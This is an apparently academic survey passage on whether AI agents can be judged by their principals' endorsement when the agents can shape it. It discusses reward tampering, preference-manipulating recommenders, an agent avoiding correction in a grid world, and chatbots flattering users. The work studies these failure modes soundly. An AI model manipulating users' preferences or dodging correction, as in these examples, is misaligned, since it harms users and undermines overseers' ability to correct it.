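Thalberg, in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action*, asks what we should make of a person who acts on her own desire when childhood conditioning produced the attitude behind it. The question arises at every order of desire, because conditioning can instil a second-order volition as well as a craving. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the replies to the regress objection into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's, and procedural ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Broadly, structural accounts concern how a person's attitudes fit together now, and procedural accounts concern how she acquired them.

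Christman's conditions are the most useful here because they apply directly to how a desire forms. Under these conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational. In *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, Quante (2012) calls this attention to a person's history a crucial advance on the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin from which Christman began.

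The reader's interest in celebrity trials would fail these conditions if she would have resisted had she seen how the recommender cultivated it. It would also fail if the recommender kept her scrolling so late that she was too tired to think about what was happening. A harder case is a subtler campaign that leaves her rested and free to examine the whole process, but gives her a slanted selection of true stories to reflect on. It is unclear whether this "inhibits" self-reflection, because she reflects a good deal and still reaches the conclusion the recommender steered her toward.

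The conditions offer a way out of the regress. We don't have to ask the reader whether she endorses being too tired to think, because exhaustion disqualifies her lack of resistance whatever she says about it. But someone else has to decide which factors disqualify it, because if she decided, the recommender could influence that decision too. A historical condition therefore stops the regress by adding a standard that doesn't rest on her endorsement, and a designer who adopts such a condition has to defend that standard on other grounds.

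### Consent after the intervention

The problem took a more practical form in a dispute about paternalism. In a 1972 passage that later writers quote, Gerald Dworkin described parents' control over a child as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of it. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, made consent the basis of a general account. She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with a person mainly for that person's own good. In her account, consent can justify such an act if the person consents beforehand, consents afterwards, or is disposed to consent afterwards. Critics objected that this would let interveners justify their acts by producing the consent themselves, for example by brainwashing.

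Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that later consent can justify an act, but he separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for your ruined belongings. For Chwang, consenting afterward means not minding the act, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. By this standard, the gardener's delight in her allotment is not subsequent consent, because she can still hold the site to account for the way it steered her. She would consent only by deciding to give up that complaint.

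An intervener who brainwashes people into not minding is still a problem for this view. Chwang first replies that brainwashing is one instance of a general puzzle about people who change their minds. We have to decide which of a person's conflicting opinions counts most, and any good answer will give more weight to the opinion she held before the brainwashing. He admits that this doesn't cover children, who may have had no earlier opinion. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children will later approve of the restrictions. Ordinary parents do this as much as cult members do, and most of us think ordinary upbringing is legitimate.

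Chwang therefore appeals to the causal chain between the act and the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties, whereas if you pull a pedestrian back from an unsafe bridge, whether he minds afterwards still depends on his own reasoning. Chwang adds that prior consent needs the same restriction, because an intervener could also brainwash someone into agreeing in advance. This is a good reply to people who trust prior consent but reject later consent. It is less useful to someone designing an agent, who needs to know which causal chains are legitimate. Chwang says he leaves that question "nebulous", and using the endorsement test to answer it would start the regress again.

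Later consent may also have a more modest use, as a guide to what an agent may do next. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interference with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. On its view, if the man on the bridge condemns the rescue, that makes any further interference wrong, but it does not make the rescue itself wrong, provided the rescuer did not know he would refuse. The gardener's reaction could guide a recommender in the same way, but only if the recommender has not already shaped it.

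### Nudges and the judgement they produce

Behavioural economists ran into this difficulty with much milder influences. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that steers people's choices without removing options or making them much more costly, such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". This is close to an endorsement test, but a nudge may alter the judgement meant to justify it.

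Sunstein took up this problem in a 2018 comment on the criterion. He sees no difficulty with many nudges. A patient who forgets his pills is glad of a reminder, and he already wanted to take them before it came. In another example, a patient named Thomas doesn't know whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he stands to lose otherwise, he agrees. If the doctor instead advises against it, stressing what he stands to lose by having it, he agrees with that too. If Thomas would be content either way, both nudges satisfy the criterion. Sunstein accepts that the criterion then leaves the nudge's designer with more than one option. Thomas's rival endorsements are like those of the student who could have taken up chess or singing, and they can arise without a manipulative machine.

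The economist Robert Sugden, a longstanding critic of nudging, doubts that there is always an underlying preference for a nudge to serve. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticised the assumption that each person has coherent preferences which would appear if we corrected her errors. A diner may take whichever of cake or fruit is at the front without making any mistake of reasoning. If so, she has no hidden preference for fruit that the cafeteria could respect. Moving the fruit forward may still be a good idea, but the cafeteria would have to defend it by appealing to her health or something else besides her own prior judgement.

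Sunstein's criterion works best when a person already has a clear preference and the nudge helps her act on it. Sugden's objection is strongest when she has no such preference. A recommender can act in both situations, by reminding a reader of a newspaper she meant to follow or by giving her an interest she had never considered. Her later satisfaction is much better evidence in favour of the reminder than of the new interest.

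### Whether all influence on endorsement is suspect

Under step 3 of the regress, any influence on endorsement is control that needs its own justification. Taken literally, this would make it wrong to tell people things. In the earlier example, whoever showed the owner of the Go program the incriminating log influenced her endorsement. It would be perverse to hide the log until she had endorsed the effect of reading it. Hiding it would also influence her endorsement, by leaving it based on a false picture.

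One way to tell informing from manipulating is to ask whether the influence makes the principal's answer more sensitive to what the agent has done. This is a better test than whether the agent told the truth, because a selection of true facts can mislead. Suppose a recommender can make good or bad changes, where a good change is one the reader would welcome if she knew everything relevant. After an honest account of each change, she endorses 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so her "yes" is nine times as likely after a good change as after a bad one. After a persuasive campaign, she endorses 90% of both kinds, so her "yes" carries no information about which kind of change it was.

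With the earlier rewards and honest accounts, a good change is worth 8.5 to the recommender and a bad one minus 3.5, so it makes only the good changes and otherwise leaves the reader alone. Her endorsement still lies on the path to utility, and the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive over it, but here the incentive leads it to act as the designers want. With the campaign available, the recommender expects 8.5 from a bad change too. That is more than the 1 it gets for leaving her alone, so it prefers the campaign to honesty whenever the change is bad. The designers therefore can't rely on the reward for endorsement to keep the account honest, and need a separate way to ensure honesty.

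The example also assumes that we know which changes the reader would welcome with full information. This may be as hard to find out as whether her endorsement is genuine, particularly for someone like the student, who would welcome either hobby. The idea is more useful at the extremes, where an agent makes its principal's judgement less sensitive to its conduct by deleting unfavourable logs, or more sensitive by publishing them. Much persuasion falls between these extremes.

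### Where the regress could stop

Several proposals break the chain, and they differ in which link they attack:

- Designers can fix the time of the judgement, and go by what the principal preferred before the agent had a chance to influence her.
- They can ask a counterfactual question about what she would have said if the agent had not influenced her.
- They can limit the process, for instance by ruling out deception however pleased she is with the result.
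- They can remove the incentive, so that the agent may still affect her endorsement but gains nothing by doing so.
- They can keep the principal able to object, so that no single endorsement has to settle the matter for good.

Step 2 fails if the test fixes the time of endorsement or asks the counterfactual question, because the agent then cannot alter the judgement that counts. With a limit on the process, the agent can still influence endorsement, but step 4 no longer holds, because the influence can be acceptable without a further endorsement. Removing the agent's incentive to influence endorsement makes any remaining influence a side effect. This stops the regress only if the test covers instrumental control alone, because step 3 still applies to side effects if they need endorsement too. A principal who can object may still be influenced, so the proposal that relies on her objections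 depends on how far the agent leaves her able to judge and refuse.

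## Judging by present preferences or by later ones

The simplest approach is to judge an agent's plan by the preferences the principal has now. The agent can't alter what she already prefers, so if only those preferences count, it gains nothing by making her easier to please. Computer scientists first worked out this idea for agents whose plans are judged by a program that computes rewards.

### Scoring every plan by the present standard

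In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number that a reward function computes from the state of the world. This function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and a user may correct it while the agent is running. An agent with access to that program can get more reward by doing its task better or by changing the reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that give the agent no reason to change the reward function. One of these is current-reward-function optimisation, which may go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

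The agent plans as follows:

1. It reads off the reward function in force at the present moment.
2. It simulates the future states that each plan would bring about, including states that come after a change to the reward function.
3. It scores all of those states with the function from step 1.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever function is in force by then.

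Write $S_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at that time. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of the first sum below, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Future reward functions appear in the first sum, so the agent can raise the total by changing them. They don't appear in the second.

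Suppose a reader values a report on local politics at 3 and one on a celebrity trial at 1, but a month of persuasion would bring her to value trial reports at 9. An ordinary agent would count each later trial report as 9, so it gains by persuading her. An agent that scores by her present preferences would still count each one as 1, so it gains nothing by persuading her. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this method as an elegant solution and notes that it is easiest to implement when the agent knows the reward function. A designer who wants to use a person's preferences must first find out what they are.

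### Whether the agent plans for a change of mind

Because step 4 starts afresh each time, the agent may undo its own work. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the value of rocks or diamonds by standing on certain squares. An agent that scores by the present function might spend several steps pushing rocks in, then push them out again once the function changes.

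The agent's response depends on whether it anticipates the change. An agent that does will predict that passing the user would lead it to collect diamonds, which are worthless by its present standard, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the possibility plans as if its present function would guide all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the special squares, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds, as the user intended. An ordinary agent sets both values to plus one and collects everything.

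For a person, the difference is between an agent that resists her changes of mind and one that goes along with them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. An assistant that anticipated this would have a reason to prevent her change of mind, perhaps by steering her away from friends who like burgers. An assistant that ignored the possibility would let her change her mind and then order the fast food.

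Everitt and colleagues say that the better design depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects the reward function from accidents or that the user can change it. Alice seems to want protection from her own later requests, which favors an agent that anticipates changes to its objective. The learning method may also determine the design without anyone choosing it deliberately. Q-learning, whose predictions assume that the best actions will follow, may naturally ignore later changes of objective. Some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally anticipate them.

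These results rest on assumptions that are easier to accept for a program than for a person. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A person's preferences are not private, because she acts on them too. Suppose she wants to be fit but hates running. An assistant that scores plans by her present wish for fitness could still get a higher score by making her like running, since she would then run. The function must also score only states of the world, regardless of which reward function is in force. But people often care what they will come to want, like the man who wished he liked mushrooms. Scoring plans by present preferences therefore removes the agent's motive to change her preferences so that they rate the outcome more highly, but it leaves other motives for changing her.

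### A model in which the person changes

Carroll and colleagues build these changes into the model itself. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state and a single reward function. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process also gives the person a changing "cognitive state". Formally it is a tuple

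$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle,$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$ and cognitive state $\theta'$. The reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ gives the value of that step as judged by the person in cognitive state $\theta$.

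The person in one cognitive state can also evaluate steps that occur when she is in another. For example, someone who is sober can have a firm view on who should hold her car keys when she is drunk. The model therefore contains several evaluations of each step, and they may conflict.

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward under $R_\theta$. A cognitive state $\theta$ is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it. The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable $\theta$. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, so it can't be ambiguous. In an ambiguous model, the designer has to add a rule that assigns a value to each possible course of events, and in doing so decides which of the person's possible preferences count.

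Carroll and colleagues argue that we only hide this choice if we treat the person's cognitive state as another part of the world and write one reward function that depends on it. Scoring each step by the preferences the person has at that step is itself one way of choosing, and a questionable one. If the function doesn't specify which preferences to use, the choice still has to be made.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

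The choice of rule matters a lot in the paper's main example. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at minus 100, even for times when he would believe them. Once influenced, he values being shown them at 100 and the system doing nothing at minus 100, even for times when he would have stopped believing.

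Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose verdict counts | Show the theories every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start, if natural (initial reward) | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start, if already influenced (initial reward) | 300 | −300 |

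Under real-time reward, the system is penalized once for overriding natural Bob and then collects 100 at every later step. Over $n$ steps, influencing him is worth $100n - 200$ and leaving him alone is worth $10n$, so influencing him is worth more when $n$ is at least 3. A system that planned fewer than three steps ahead would leave him alone, though short planning has its own problems. Final reward is even more permissive because it never counts natural Bob's objection. Even over a single step, influencing Bob earns 100 from the influenced Bob at the end, while leaving him alone earns 10 from natural Bob.

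Defenders of real-time reward can reply that, given these numbers, influence is the right choice. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were so bad for Bob, natural Bob should have scored it much lower than minus 100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this invites the two Bobs to vote strategically. Natural Bob could lower his score until influence no longer increased the total, influenced Bob could then raise his until it did, and the scores would never settle. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both, which philosophers and economists dispute.

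A second example poses a harder problem for real-time reward. Suppose a gloomy person rates inaction 5 and an influence that would cheer her up 0, but once cheerful she rates them 25 and 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, inaction earns a total of 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximizes real-time reward will therefore influence her against her wishes in both states, because she rates everything higher when cheerful. Someone who thinks that cheerfulness is simply good for her may accept this result, but that justifies the influence by her welfare rather than her endorsement.

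These rules matter because existing training methods resemble them. A recommender that learns from clicks as they arrive comes close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles final reward, because people rate each answer after reading it. This training can therefore favour answers that win the reader over by flattery or by hiding information. In a later part of Alice's story, her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat well. She ends up content with a bad diet and endorses the assistant's behaviour, though at the start she would have been horrified. The match is only approximate, and Carroll and colleagues need strong idealisations to draw it, such as the assumption that the state always reveals the person's cognitive state.

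### Lock-in and the unhappy poet

Initial reward protects natural Bob only because he starts out natural. If the designers record his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him the theories. If he somehow returned to his natural state and wanted them to stop, the system would try to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. This is lock-in, which holds a person to the preferences they had when the designers recorded them.

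Lock-in can also harm someone whom nobody has manipulated. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that first learns what its user Charlie approves of and then optimises long conversations by that standard. If Charlie approves of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them.

They find the same problem in a cooking game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player gets points for the soup and also enjoys some jobs more than others. Doing a job makes the player like it more, so a player who at first likes only delivering plates would like both jobs equally after carrying one onion. A robot that optimises the player's initial preferences would stop the player from ever putting an onion in the pot, even when doing so would raise the score. Under real-time reward, the robot might instead block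 the plates until the player came to love carrying onions, because each soup offers three onions to carry and only one plate to deliver. The researchers reasoned through these scenarios for a known test environment, so the scenarios show what behaviour each rule favours, not how often trained robots behave this way.

Recording preferences again from time to time doesn't always help, because a user whom the system has kept in one frame of mind may report the same ones, as influenced Bob would. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole populations, and argues that systems strongly aligned to users' historical preferences will fit a changing society less and less well.

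Initial reward can give an agent a reason to change someone, as shown by the case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. By his present preferences, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he will then judge each step of his life at minus 10. Changing the numbers can make the gap between his present and later judgments as wide as we like, so a policy that is perfect by someone's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by the preferences she has while living with it.

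This doesn't contradict the result about current-reward-function agents. Derek's later dislike of poetry does nothing to bring about the poetry, so it may count as a side effect under the formula for the instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a rule creates an incentive to influence preferences if every optimal policy makes those preferences develop differently from how they would under inaction, whether or not the change is a means to anything. The broader definition seems more useful in Derek's case, since he is equally miserable whether his dislike is a means or a side effect.

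An agent that rechecked Derek's preferences before each action would stop pushing him once he hated being a poet. This would help him somewhat, but only after the damage was done, and the agent would start pushing again if giving up poetry revived his ambition. The same agent would never stop influencing Bob once his preferences had changed, because he would want more conspiracy theories each time it checked.

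### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose verdict counts. Some of them also restrict which policies the system may consider.

| Rule | How it judges a policy | What it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the preferences held at that step | Influence that earns back the cost of early objections | Converts Bob, and can defy every version of a person |
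| Final reward | Every step by the preferences held at the end | Any influence that produces a pleased enough judge | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step by the preferences held at the start | Whatever those preferences favour, including changing the person | Causes lock-in, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences the person would have had by then under inaction | Whatever those preferences favour | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and still pushes Derek |
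| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the course of preferences unchanged | Help that doesn't alter how preferences develop | Forbids welcome influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by present preferences | Influence that pays off at once | Still serves clickbait, keeps an influenced Bob influenced, and makes the system less capable |
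| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Whatever that function favours | Someone must choose the function, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
| Unanimity (the paper's "ParetoUD") | By every reachable reward function, each comparing the policy with inaction | Influence that no version of the person thinks worse than inaction | May permit nothing but inaction |

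In the clickbait entry, a user enjoys sensational headlines at first and then loses trust in the site. A system that optimizes only for the next click still shows these headlines, because the loss of trust comes later.

The examples behind this table are tiny, with two or three cognitive states and values that the researchers chose themselves. They prove that each rule can go wrong, which is all the researchers claim, but not how often each would go wrong with real users. The researchers also assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, so choosing between the rules is hard even when the system knows exactly what people want at each moment. In practice, the system would have to learn the reward functions and how they change, which makes things harder.

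### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The unanimity rule is the most cautious of the eight and the closest to the endorsement test. It has two parts. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total for policy $\pi$ by the standard of $R_\theta$, and let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of always doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

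Inaction always meets this condition, since it is never worse than itself. The second part therefore selects a qualifying policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

The rule works best in the case of Taylor, another of the paper's characters, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could encourage either career or leave things as they are. The cook Taylor might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, so the model is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Both careers pass the first part of the rule, and inaction fails the second. The system may therefore influence Taylor without anyone having to decide whether a cook's satisfaction counts for more than a teacher's.

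Inaction always passes the first part of the rule, but it can fail the second if another option is better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) overlooks this when it says that inaction always satisfies the full rule. The rule also doesn't determine which career to encourage, and Carroll and colleagues use an arbitrary tie-break. They suggest that methods from voting theory might divide the gains more fairly between the versions of a person. Nor does the rule settle between chess and choral singing for the student who would have been glad of either.

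Unanimity also offers some defence against the endorsement regress. A system can't pass the test just by changing a person so that she approves of what it did, because its actions must also be acceptable by the preferences she started with. In 2022 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, under which people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it, not only afterwards. His test uses an overall judgement, in which a person may already give some weight to how she will see things at other times. Carroll and colleagues regard their first condition as a generalisation of his test to policies with many steps.

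The veto is also why the rule so often selects inaction. By natural Bob's standard, each showing of a conspiracy theory scores 110 less than doing nothing, whenever it happens and whatever Bob believes at the time, so any policy that shows him even one fails. Influenced Bob scores three steps of inaction at minus 300, but this has no effect because the rule only compares policies with inaction and doesn't test whether inaction itself is acceptable. Unanimity selects inaction in four of the five examples for which the paper lists the best policies, if ordinary news counts as doing nothing in the clickbait case. *Constructive Alignment* also predicts that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings.

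The collapse should get worse as systems become more persuasive, because a person's preferences in any reachable cognitive state can veto an action, even if only a dreadful policy would produce that state. Suppose a new technique could convince Bob that any help from a machine is wicked. He would then prefer inaction to having the system sort his email, so the rule would forbid the system to sort it now, even if the system did not plan to use the technique. Each additional reachable state can add vetoes but cannot remove any. A designer could exclude the states that result from bad influence, but would first need to know which influence is bad.

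One could replace the vetoes with weights. Pettigrew has also argued that a person facing a choice that will change her should maximise a weighted average of her present and possible future selves' utilities. This would let Alice's assistant give some weight to the Alice who wants fast food without obeying her. Carroll and colleagues think the proposal is a significant step forward but see problems with it. If a person sets new weights at every decision, her plans may become inconsistent even when each set of weights is reasonable. It is also unclear how to separate the weight natural Bob gives to being a happy conspiracy theorist from his present dislike of the idea, since the dislike may already include that weight. Other philosophers, including L. A. Paul, doubt there is any rational basis for choices that change who one is.

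When the unanimity requirement rules out every option, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers might reconsider building the system. This seems reasonable for a feed that can work only by converting people. But for a tutor or a therapist's assistant, whose purpose is to change people, the requirement would give a great deal of power to whichever possible version of the student or client is hardest to please.

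### Two stories with the same numbers

Another example has the same states, actions, transitions and values as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "nudge" in place of "conspiracy theory". Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she values a nudge at minus 100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at minus 100, even for times when she would be tired and not want to be nudged.

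Many people would side with natural Bob over the conspiracy theorist, and with energised Diana over Diana on the couch. If they are right, no rule based on the mathematics alone can get both cases right, because it must treat them alike. Under real-time reward, the agent nudges Diana and converts Bob, while under unanimity it leaves both alone. The causal diagram failed in the same way, because it did not distinguish the Go program's stones from its servers. Recording what the person wants in every cognitive state adds a great deal of information to that diagram, but it does not show which state's preferences should count.

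Someone might deny that the cases differ and say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they call the nudge potentially paternalistic. Someone else might say that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases differ. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant and express it as reward. They do suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another, which would give the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin describe a place in the model. This would distinguish the cases if Diana, even when tired, wanted to become more energetic and Bob didn't want to become a conspiracy theorist.

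Another way to separate the cases is to look at why the preferences changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral judgements, the latest ones or some combination when they differ from one occasion to another. Its answer depends on the mechanism behind the change. The system should generally follow the later judgements if they are better formed, but it may be better to discount the change if the person no longer weighs all the information in front of her. On this view, a judgement has no authority merely because it came first or last. As with Christman's conditions on how desires form, someone has to say which mechanisms are legitimate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* relays a 2026 argument by Kanwal and Tran that moves still further from choosing between earlier and later preferences, and treats alignment as a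 matter of regulating how AI systems affect the development of human preferences.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy for people who change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people have no unifying theory of how to help a changing person either, yet generally help one another in acceptable ways. They also note that societies live with similar impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. The comparison with human helpers is encouraging for a tutor or trainer about as persuasive as a human. But friends and teachers can usually change a person only so much, and others who knew her before can object if they go wrong. There is much less reason for optimism about a system that could move her into almost any cognitive state, particularly if it talks to her alone.

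## Judging by what the principal would have said without the agent's influence

The gardener's present delight comes partly from the recommender, and the tastes she had when she joined the site are a year out of date. We could instead ask what she would think of gardening posts today if the site had never steered her towards them. Her answer would be counterfactual assent, meaning what a principal would have said or preferred under specified different conditions. The natural-shifts rule in the previous section uses the same idea.

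The agent can't influence the principal's hypothetical answer, which stops the endorsement regress. But nobody ever hears that answer, so someone has to predict it, and most of the difficulties lie in doing so.

### Scoring posts by the original user's clicks

The redesigned recommender mentioned earlier is the simplest system of this kind. As Carey and colleagues explain, the incentive to control opinions depends on two arrows in the diagram, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. Designers can do little about the first, because reading changes people. They can remove the second by scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of on real clicks. The posts may still influence her opinions, but no path runs from those influenced opinions to utility, so the instrumental control incentive over them disappears.

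In the earlier numerical example, the ordinary recommender shows political posts because they get eight clicks and apolitical ones get six. The redesigned one counts only the five clicks that political posts would get from a calm user, so it shows the apolitical posts instead. The user stays calm, and the site gets two fewer clicks.

Clicks are a poor record of what someone endorses, but a designer could replace them with the original user's considered verdict without changing the diagram's structure.

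The click model must describe the user before the system influenced her. If it is trained on data from people halfway through a feed, it will include the changes that earlier posts made in them. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered that post alone. Carey and colleagues had suggested showing each user only one post, or assuming that posts have independent effects.

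In a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, Koen Holtman, who had written a paper on similar designs, objects that the independence assumption is false in practice and that learning from one post per user throws away most of the data. The resulting recommender may be much worse, measured by either profit or satisfaction. Inferring one person's original opinions from her clicks alone is also hard, so a real site would have to pool the clicks of many users and sort those users into interest groups. It would then be very hard to separate their opinions before the posts from their opinions afterward.

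### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman test the design on the matchmaking software described earlier, which pits a new player against a stronger one with an expensive weapon so that the new player will buy that weapon. The redesigned software would predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But a match also teaches the player how to play. The instruction to restore the original rankings therefore includes an unstated requirement to leave the player's new knowledge unchanged.

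This works in the first version of the game. A plain longsword costs \$5 and a flashy sword costs \$20, but they are equally good, and the player knows it. An opponent with either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. Ordinary software predicts \$20 from the flashy opponent and \$5 from the plain one, so it picks the flashy one. The redesigned software predicts \$5 from both, because a player with the original rankings would buy the cheaper sword. It therefore values the two matches equally and could still pick the manipulative one.

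In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently, so an opponent with a mace changes both the rankings and the skills the player starts to learn.

| Case | Player's rankings | Player's knowledge | Spending | Does it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | Original | Sword-fighting | \$5 | Yes |
| Opponent has a mace | Mace overrated | Mace-fighting | \$20 | Yes |
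| What the software must predict | Original | Mace-fighting | Unknown | No |

Two hypotheses fit everything the software can observe. If spending depends on rankings, the third case is worth \$5 and the redesign works. If spending depends on knowledge, the third case is worth \$20 and the software pushes the mace as it did before. More players wouldn't help distinguish the hypotheses, because each adds another instance of the first two rows.

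Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the two variables have mutual information, meaning that the value of one is evidence about the other. Manipulative matches are correlated with high spending, so anything typical of those matches is too. Restoring the original rankings may weaken that correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear.

In a large population, a few players might be in the third case. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did, with unpredictable results.

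### The reply and the rejoinder

Carey and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem. They warned in their paper that the lack of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can serve as a proxy for another. In the reply that explained the word "instrumental", Everitt agreed that side effects on a variable are a particular concern when that variable and utility are statistically dependent. But he defended the claim that controlling a variable can be a subgoal only if the diagram admits an incentive over it.

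Armstrong thought that calling the influence a side effect understated the danger. He replied that when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt acknowledged that there might be "some interesting subtleties lurking there".

Armstrong seems right about the practical risk. The matchmaking software would change players' rankings in the direction that sells maces, not at random, as we tend to expect of a side effect. The theorem still holds, because once a modeller adds the player's knowledge to the diagram, that knowledge lies on a path to utility and the criterion identifies it. But a designer who worries about rankings may never think to add it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* later acknowledged this gap by requiring that unmotivated influence on the protected variable be unlikely to do harm,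 and it connects this requirement to Armstrong and Gorman's problem.

Holtman would treat knowledge the same way as rankings, so that the software predicts what a player with the original rankings and the original knowledge would spend. That avoids the mixed case. But a match can affect spending in other ways. For example, the opponent might win and steal everything the player owns, which the player must then replace. As a designer neutralises each of these effects, the software becomes less able to raise purchases, and Holtman remarks that choosing opponents at random would be less cumbersome. He also says he can't tell whether the problem in the example is meant to be that the software maximises purchases or that it manipulates rankings. If the problem is maximising purchases, the designers should change that objective, which doesn't require a counterfactual.

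He is more positive about the recommender. Suppose it plans a sequence of five suggested posts, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it changes her opinion of pandas, and she then clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so an ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas. The redesigned recommender ignores the change of opinion and gives every panda post a 0.4 chance of a click. It calculates an average of about 0.66 clicks for the panda sequence, so it shows cats.

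Holtman describes this as a kind of myopia, in which the system puts less effort into changing the user's opinions than it could benefit from. He prefers to say that the design "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it, since other routes to the same influence may remain. In the panda case, it suppresses the incentive the designers were worried about, which was to change the user's opinions now to get more clicks later. The mace example doesn't cancel this gain, because in the panda case the system has accurate information about how a user with her original opinions would respond to each post.

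### Learning a standard that the agent can't influence

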